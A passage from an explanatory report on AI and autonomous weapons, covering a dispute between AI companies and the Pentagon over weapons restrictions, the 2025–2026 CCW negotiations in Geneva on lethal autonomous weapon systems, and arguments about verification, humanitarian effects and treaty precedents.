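| Google, 2018–2025 | Not a contract term | Public pledge not to develop AI for weapons |

Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published and the government later used in court. He was describing a competitor on the day it took over Anthropic's role, so his view should be discounted somewhat. A technical control can still stop a forbidden use that nobody reports, which Anthropic's clause could not do. Its value depends on whether OpenAI would use it against a paying customer.

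Google and other companies that want new AI contracts face the same "any lawful use" requirement under Hegseth's January memo. This puts a cautious supplier at a disadvantage, since a rival can win the contract by accepting the clause. But Google dropped its pledge almost a year before the memo, so government compulsion does not explain every case of a company loosening its limits. Anthropic kept both of its restrictions despite the threat to its revenue, which shows that a company with other customers to sustain it can refuse the clause, at least for several months.

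Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons could bind the Pentagon only as long as the Pentagon was willing to accept it in order to use Claude. After Anthropic refused to drop the restriction, the department cancelled the company's contracts and began removing Claude from its systems. Any autonomous weapon the department builds with another company's model will not be subject to Anthropic's terms.

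Officials evidently still wanted the company's technology. In April, while government lawyers were defending the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence. Journalists reported at the time that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. Lin took this as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage. The government's interest also gave Anthropic some bargaining power, which a supplier with an easily replaced product would not have had.

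Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, also includes a clause on ending contracts with companies that do not comply with the government's requirements. Ending a contract is a more ordinary measure than a designation. The supplier loses the government's business, but the government does not label it a security risk or scare off its other customers. Lin's ruling leaves agencies free to end contracts lawfully. For a small company that sells mainly to the military, losing the contract could be enough pressure to comply.

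## The Geneva talks on a treaty

A treaty on autonomous weapons, unlike Anthropic's restriction, could bind every army whose government joined, whichever company supplied the software. Governments have discussed the idea in Geneva since 2013. In November 2026 they agreed to work on a text until 2028 but did not decide whether the text would be binding.

### A convention that any member can block

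The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Its main text is a framework, and five attached protocols deal with particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, or with the remains of weapons. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons mostly want a sixth protocol.

The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop negotiations from opening. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) points out that individual great powers can therefore block decisions. The same rule helps to keep those powers in the talks, because nobody can outvote them.

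The parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings, and a group of governmental experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the experts adopted eleven guiding principles, which affirm that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and that human responsibility cannot pass to machines, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. In 2023 the parties asked the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument" within three years, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, produced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it. In September 2025, 42 countries declared it a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

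### What the draft would forbid and restrict

The experts began 2026 with the draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. It would prohibit the use of such a weapon in three situations:

- The weapon causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, is inherently indiscriminate, or is otherwise impossible to use lawfully.
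- Its users can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires in the circumstances.
- Its users direct it at civilians or civilian property.

The law of armed conflict already forbids all of this, whatever the weapon. The draft would also have states refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that they can't use lawfully, except for a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some observers called this exception a loophole. The chair had taken the exception from the treaty banning cluster munitions but left out that treaty's reporting duties.

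The draft would allow other autonomous weapons under "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It does not require a person to approve each attack, but it says states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and use the weapons only against "military objects". States should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, and make sure that it can be switched off in time or can destroy or disable itself.

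States "should" take most of these measures, wording that usually signals a recommendation in a legal text. Acheson reports complaints that the draft also recommended legal reviews, testing and training rather than requiring them.

### A radar hunter and a drone that hunts people

The December draft would treat a radar-seeking munition like the Harpy differently from a drone that searches a wood and attacks anyone in enemy uniform.

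| Question | Radar-seeking munition | Drone that selects people |
|---|---|---|
| Does the definition cover it? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it unlawful in every use? | No, because a military radar is a lawful target | Not obviously, because enemy soldiers are lawful targets |
| Can its users anticipate and limit the effects? | Probably over a desert, much less so over a city | Doubtful if it can't recognise surrender or wounds |
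| Does it attack only "military objects"? | Yes | No, because people aren't objects |
| Can it operate without a radio link? | Yes, if it can destroy or disable itself | The same |

The air force could therefore use its munition, but it would have to choose limits. The draft gives no figures, so one government might allow a search of ten square kilometres for half an hour and another a search of a whole province for nine hours.

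The phrase "military objects" is the clearest obstacle to the infantry drone, but it appears only in the list of things that states should do. The ICRC wanted a firmer rule. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that react to a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. This would forbid the infantry drone but allow the radar hunter and a drone that looks for tanks, even though tanks have people inside them.

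The ICRC proposed a second limit, to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. An army may lawfully attack many other things while the enemy is using them. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A drone with a picture of the bus in its memory might attack it a day later, when it is full of commuters. Earlier drafts included such a limit, but the chair's draft report of July 2026 did not.

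### The experts' last day

Varella (2026), in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*, reports that just over 40 states backed negotiations at the start of a session in March and more than 70 did by the end of the week, after a group of African states joined. At the same session, the United States rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

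On 4 September the group adopted its report by consensus. The report contains the definition and a requirement for "control and human judgment", a phrase that the American delegation accepted and later praised. In den Bosch called the agreement "a monumental result" at a preparatory meeting the following week.

Other delegates at that meeting listed what the group had cut. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, Ireland regretted the loss of passages on predictability, reliability and traceability, on ethics, and on legal reviews of modified weapons. Brazil said all the earlier versions had mentioned reliability and predictability. The December draft omitted both, but they were back in the text by June.

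Brazil also objected that the final report did not recognise the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. That ban was the part of the December draft most likely to keep a radar-hunting weapon away from a city. Existing law still forbids indiscriminate attacks, but the report doesn't apply that rule to autonomous weapons as directly as the draft did. According to a Lieber Institute commentary, the report does "little more than reiterate" existing law.

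Austria's delegate attributed the late changes to "a few delegations". The Washington Post named the United States and Russia, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks. 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's report, describes a closed meeting with the UN's cameras off, to which each country brought about ten lawyers. The edits came too fast for smaller delegations to follow. One deleted passage would have required people to review AI-identified targets before an attack.

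The American delegate gave a milder explanation, saying the group had run out of time to agree on some topics, such as when to review modified systems. But according to the Post, several of the deleted provisions resembled rules in the Pentagon's directive. The United States may have been less worried about the rules than about losing the freedom to change them, since it can rewrite its directive on its own but would need other countries' agreement to change a treaty.

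### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The parties met for their review conference on 16 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, describes an Irish-led group's proposal for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. Ireland, Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium and New Zealand wanted governments to finish a binding treaty within a year.

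*Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reports that a dispute over the rights of observers held up the conference on its first day. Russia objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates carried on informally, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which is based on reports by Politico and NPR.

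*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon, the binding protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Later versions mentioned "an instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the screen showed a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

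Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three. Under the adopted mandate, states are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and government experts will report back in 2028.

The change of verb probably matters less than the argument over it suggests. Even the two o'clock version required consensus, so Russia could have blocked any treaty at the end of the negotiations. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more, because those words would have committed governments to including some. The new mandate still goes a little further than the old one, under which the experts could write only the elements of an instrument. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament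 chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty.

### Who wanted what

The clearest evidence of governments' positions is what their delegates said at the preparatory meeting in September.

| Government | Next step it wanted | Position on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | A group that remains a forum for discussion | Saw no convincing case for new restrictions |
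| United States | Several years of work on how existing law applies | Did not call for binding rules, and proposed voluntary exchanges about national practice |
| Israel | More discussion under a new mandate | Stressed that the report leaves the form of any outcome open |
| China | A mandate that everyone accepts | Supported developing rules, without saying whether they should be binding |
| India | More time for deliberation | Warned against hampering legitimate research |
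| France | Negotiations if possible, otherwise whatever could win consensus | Wanted work to continue on a future instrument |
| Austria, Brazil and Ireland | Negotiations | Wanted a new protocol |

Ukraine did not speak in this debate. The ICRC, which attends as an observer, was the bluntest. Its delegate used a dozen synonyms for "finished" to say that the experts' old mandate was over, and said the only sensible next step was to write a treaty.

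Reports of the November conference agree that Russia was the main obstacle but differ about which other countries were obstacles. Løvold blames Russia and the United States. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), again relaying the Guardian, attributes the failure to Russian objections. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

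These accounts partly address different questions: whether to negotiate, and whether the result should be binding. Russia refused to negotiate at all. A government could agree to negotiate and still want a voluntary code, so the reported positions of France and Germany are compatible. The Guardian listed both among 50 states that called for a negotiating mandate in October. In November, according to Politico, France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

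The consensus rule also makes it hard to tell how strongly the others objected. Russia's refusal was enough to block the two o'clock text, so we don't know whether the United States would have blocked it alone. It had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, which suggests that it would at least have resisted. Turkey had been more explicit, with its delegate saying on 4 September that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, according to the United Nations transcript.

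### Does existing law already cover these weapons?

Russia argues that the law of armed conflict applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that states should decide for themselves how to control them. This argument has some force, since the draft's three prohibitions mostly repeated that law. An army that used a drone to attack civilians would be committing a crime even without a new protocol.

The law is less clear about what an attacker must do beforehand. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the actual object that the weapon attacks. The crew that launches a radar-seeking munition doesn't yet know which object that will be, so nobody can complete the verification when switching the weapon on. The crew might reply that they met the duty by entering the signal of a military radar. A government that accepts Sari's reading would have to restrict such weapons more tightly than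 one that accepts the crew's.

Governments could settle this without a treaty by agreeing on how to interpret the law, which is roughly what the United States proposed. Austria worries that they would instead develop a "myriad of national approaches". Governments tried to agree on a common interpretation in the September report, but could do so only after removing much of the detail. The same governments would have to approve the details of a treaty under this convention, so making the rules binding would not by itself make them agree.

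### Would rivals cheat?

Inspectors can check a treaty limit on missiles by counting them, but software is much harder to inspect. Suppose a treaty allowed drones with image recognition only if a pilot marked each target. An inspector could examine 10,000 drones in a warehouse and find that they all complied, but the army could install different software the night before an offensive. After an attack, the wreckage might not show who or what had chosen the target, as with the Kargu-2 in Libya.

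AMC Insights (2026), an Uppsala University publication, argues that verification is possible but requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. New START, the last treaty that monitored the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Verifying limits on weapon software would require more trust between the two governments than they now have over warheads.

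Supporters can reply that much of the law of armed conflict works without inspections. The ban on killing prisoners has no inspectors, and some armies break it, but it still gives soldiers a reason to refuse orders to kill and courts a basis for trials. This comparison works best if breaking the rule brings little military advantage. If drones that choose their own targets could break through a front line that jamming had closed to piloted ones, an army facing defeat would have a strong reason to cheat, and its enemy would have a reason to leave the treaty. A requirement to limit the area and duration of a search would be easier to keep, because commanders have their own reasons to want those limits.

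### Could a ban cost civilian lives?

Russia's delegate also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Ronald Arkin develops this argument further, reasoning that robots feel no anger or fear. If such weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers, some of the people a ban was meant to protect would die because of it.

The argument is strongest for attacks on equipment, which the ICRC's proposal would still allow. For attacks on people, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons would not create a significant risk of killing people unlawfully, including soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Nobody has published error rates that would settle the matter. A treaty could require governments to reconsider a ban on such weapons after, say, ten years, when there might be better evidence.

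Even a weapon that a careful army uses well may spread to other users. The ICRC fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire drones that hunt people. The drones wouldn't come with an army's training and legal advice. A ban on making these weapons would address this risk better than rules for using them. But small drones and recognition software also have many civilian uses, so a determined group could still combine them into a weapon.

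### Blinding lasers and landmines

The same convention has banned a weapon before armies used it widely. In 1995 its parties adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. The protocol has no system of inspections. The United States and China, which had both developed such weapons, later joined it, as did Russia.

Governments gave up little by agreeing to ban blinding lasers. They kept the lasers that measure distances and guide missiles, and they had other ways to stop an enemy soldier. They would give up far more under a ban on all autonomous weapons, because it would cover guns like Phalanx that protect ships from missiles. A ban only on autonomous weapons that select people as targets would be more like the laser ban. But jamming in Ukraine already gives both armies a reason to let drones choose targets, so governments may find this ban harder to accept the longer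 they wait.

Governments can negotiate a ban outside the convention if it fails to produce one, as they did with landmines. In 1996 the convention's parties tightened their rules on mines but did not prohibit anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere. They finished a treaty banning these mines completely in September 1997, under rules that let them vote. More than 160 countries eventually joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not.

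A treaty can influence governments that stay outside it. The United States did not join the ban on anti-personnel mines, but it used almost none in the two decades that followed. In 2024 it agreed to supply some to Ukraine, which had joined the treaty. The following year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which had accepted the ban when they felt safer, announced that they were leaving because they feared a Russian attack.

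Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take a similar route. Singapore's delegate warned in September that binding rules would hardly be effective without the states that have the most advanced weapons. A treaty among willing states could still shrink the market by stopping its members from buying or making drones that select human targets, but it would not stop Russia from using the V2U.

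Article 8 of the convention also lets a majority of the parties call a conference to negotiate a protocol, as Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains. That takes 65 governments, and the campaign counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the experts' text, so the proposal would fail if two of them changed their minds. The conference would also have to adopt the protocol "in the same manner" as the original convention, which governments adopted by consensus, so Russia could argue that it still had a veto.
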